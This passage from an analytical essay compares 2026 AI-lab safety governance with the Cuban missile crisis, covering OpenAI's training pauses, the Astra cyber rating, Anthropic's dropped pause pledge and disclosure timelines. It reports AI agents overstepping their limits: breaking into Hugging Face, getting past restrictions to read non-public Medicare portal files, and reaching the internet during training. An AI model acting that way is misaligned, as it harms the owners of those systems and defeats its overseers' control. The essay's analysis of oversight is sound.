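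OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI makes this claim already knowing what the monitors needed to find. It is also unclear how staff will treat the rule after stopping work for many false alarms.

### The pause of 18 August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave as reasons the Hugging Face incident, early evidence about Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in the company's own research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. The two-week pause covered one stage of training, in which models learn by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI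 meant to release.

The decision to pause training belonged to OpenAI's leaders. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety managers, makes recommendations to them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the pause, and the company could resume training without asking a regulator.

OpenAI soon had to suspend training again, this time for the rest of September, after a faulty setting let one of its advanced models get online during training on 20 September. It then decided to train its most advanced models with stored copies of web pages instead of access to the live internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site.

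### The Medicare portal

On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what happened next.

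Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it later while reviewing billions of test and training runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for reporting such flaws about a "security vulnerability". Staff checked that inbox once a day and began dealing with the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

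| Stage | Cuba, 1962 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to its discovery | 28 days, from the first MRBM equipment at San Cristóbal to NPIC's reading of the film | Up to 54 days |
| From discovery to the head of government or his office | About 17 hours | At least 38 days |
| From there to the public | 6 days | About 5 days |

The main difference is in the middle row. Kennedy had given orders in advance on how officials should report such news. In 2026, OpenAI took at least 29 of the 38 days, and the Australian government took the other nine. Albanese complained, with good reason, that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)), but his own office then waited more than a week for another part of his government to pass on the news.

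It would be unfair to expect the same speed in both cases. A problem with a statistics website did not need a prime minister's immediate attention, and Richard Marles, Albanese's deputy, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the flaw was in a public website, and OpenAI knew about it for a month before Services Australia did. That was a long time to leave the website's owner uninformed, because somebody else could have used the flaw.

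The Australian government's response dealt mostly with its own systems. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* lists a taskforce to review how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI, a forensic investigation, and a request to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected site. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that departments also had to review their outdated computer systems. These measures were sensible. Albanese could also tell OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern", but OpenAI decided what to change about its agents. In Information Age's view, the breach has strengthened the case for an Australian AI safety law in 2027.

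### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI handled the warning about Astra much faster. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The public learned of it about as quickly as Kennedy had learned of the missiles.

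On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level. The level comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to rank the risks of its models (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026)). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

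OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was sure. When it announced the August pause, it cited its uncertainty about Astra as a reason for caution, whereas the estimators of September 1962 had taken a lack of direct evidence as a reason to expect no missiles.

OpenAI's framework allowed it to release a model at the Critical level, provided that stronger safeguards were in place during development and before release. On 3 September, two days after the declaration, it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, but only a small group of testers got its full hacking abilities. OpenAI had written the threshold and run the tests, and it also judged whether the safeguards were good enough to sell the product.

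OpenAI was also changing the rules while it applied them. On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and the declaration, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework. She put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent, so OpenAI was spending real money on safety. It also had good reason to revise rules that had not prevented the break-in. Even so, it is hard for outsiders to hold a company to a standard that it starts to rewrite just as a model is about to reach it.

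By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own employees, and another before release. It had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording permits the group to review decisions but does not promise that it will review every one.

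### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, sets out its thresholds and precautions in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

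The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a related argument from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who wrote that the company had paused training even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

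Invented figures help to show when this argument works. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident this year, independently of one another:

*chance of at least one accident = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent*

If one company pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. The pause is worth making, although most of the danger remains. But if the other four hurry to take advantage and each one's risk rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the total is back at 40 per cent. If all five pause, none of them can cause such an accident through new training. The benefit of one company's pause therefore depends heavily on how its rivals react, and a company that wants to keep going has an interest in assuming that they will react badly.

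The exception for companies without a lead also weakens the promise. Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, and in a close race none is. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause when competition was fiercest and they were most tempted to cut corners.

The AI publication Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, which turned out to be too strong. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said it decided this independently of any security incidents. The companies were still willing to stop when their leaders thought it wise, and in Anthropic's case no earlier promise had forced the delay.

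Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would add enough safety to justify the burden if only one company did it. InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change, so neither company acted alone, whether or not one influenced the other.

### The developer tests its own product

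The interpreters at NPIC had not built the missiles and would lose nothing by finding them. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may have to delay a product it has spent a great deal of money on, so even honest leaders have a motive to prefer the more reassuring reading of an ambiguous test.

The developer also has an advantage that Kennedy lacked, because it can test a model whenever it likes, without waiting for clear skies or risking a pilot. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August is evidence that a company will sometimes publish bad news about its product quickly. The news was not wholly bad for business, though, because a model that can find security flaws is also useful to people who want to repair them.

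Employees may judge the risks differently from their managers. Khaleej Times' *Governments warned* (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November that unnamed staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that some unreleased models might be unsafe to release. This account doesn't show how many people are worried or what they have seen. McCone could take his doubts to the President, who could send an aircraft to check, but an anonymous employee who talks to a journalist cannot set off anything comparable.

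### Disputed measurements

The missile trailers were 67 feet long no matter who measured them, but a model's abilities depend on how it is tested, including what tools it has and which safeguards are on. OpenAI turns off some safeguards in its cybersecurity tests to find out the most a model can do. In November Anthropic tested agents in deliberately weakened environments, and Rayad Kamal Ayub, a security executive, told Khaleej Times that the results could not establish how often attacks would occur in ordinary use. A company and its critics can therefore agree on a test result and still disagree about how dangerous the model is.

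Altman and Brockman have proposed basing shared limits on a measure called perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

*perplexity = 1 ÷ the average probability that the model gave to each piece that came next*

The average is a geometric mean, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave each correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

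Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 10. Another model that gives the whole passage the same probability, but splits it into 125 pieces, would look much better, with a perplexity of about 6.3, despite predicting the text equally well.

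Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. In October 1962, by contrast, British officers could examine the photographs themselves.

### Domestic firms and foreign governments

Kennedy was trying to remove a foreign power's weapons from Cuba, and nobody in his government wanted them to stay. A president who restrained OpenAI or Anthropic would be acting against companies that employ Americans and make products other parts of the government may want. OpenAI argues that states have a growing interest in the most powerful systems for national security and competitiveness. A warning that a model is good at hacking could make some officials want to restrict it and others want to use it.

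In another way, the president's task would be easier than Kennedy's. Kennedy could not send inspectors to a Soviet factory or take Khrushchev to court, but Congress can give officials the power to inspect or sue an American company, and no company can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The main obstacle is getting political support for using the law.

Foreign governments have fewer options. Australia's position was closer to that of America's allies in 1962, who could suffer from Washington's decisions but had little say in them. Albanese could protect Australian websites and complain to Altman, but he could not control how OpenAI tested its agents in the United States.

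Even a determined American government could not restrain frontier AI alone. Kennedy needed an agreement only with Khrushchev, who could order all the missiles out of Cuba. An agreement on AI would have to include several companies and more than one state, and each could fear that the others were cheating. Altman and Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit. They also propose limits, set by society, on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They leave open how anyone would enforce these limits and what role governments would play. Their proposal came within hours of Anthropic's Dario Amodei presenting ideas for legislation on the pace of development.

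### Kennedy's line was also his own

A defender of the companies could answer that Kennedy's commitment was self-imposed too. No law required him to set a threshold in September 1962, and by 16 October he was having second thoughts about it. By that comparison, it seems harsh to dismiss a company's threshold because the company wrote it.

The companies' promises have some legal force that Kennedy's lacked, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework. There can also be good reasons to abandon a promise. Kennedy had one if McNamara was right that the missiles barely mattered militarily. Anthropic could likewise argue that pausing alone would set it back a great deal without making anyone safer.

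This is a fair reply to anyone who objects only that the thresholds are voluntary. But Kennedy's promise was harder to escape because he had made it at a news conference and Congress had taken a similar position. He could not have redefined "offensive" in October without answering to voters and senators.

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules openly, and journalists reported both changes, but neither company needed anyone else's consent. Anthropic removed a promise to stop. OpenAI seems to have made its procedures stricter, since it now requires more evidence that a model is safe before it moves to the next stage, but it could relax them again without outside consent.
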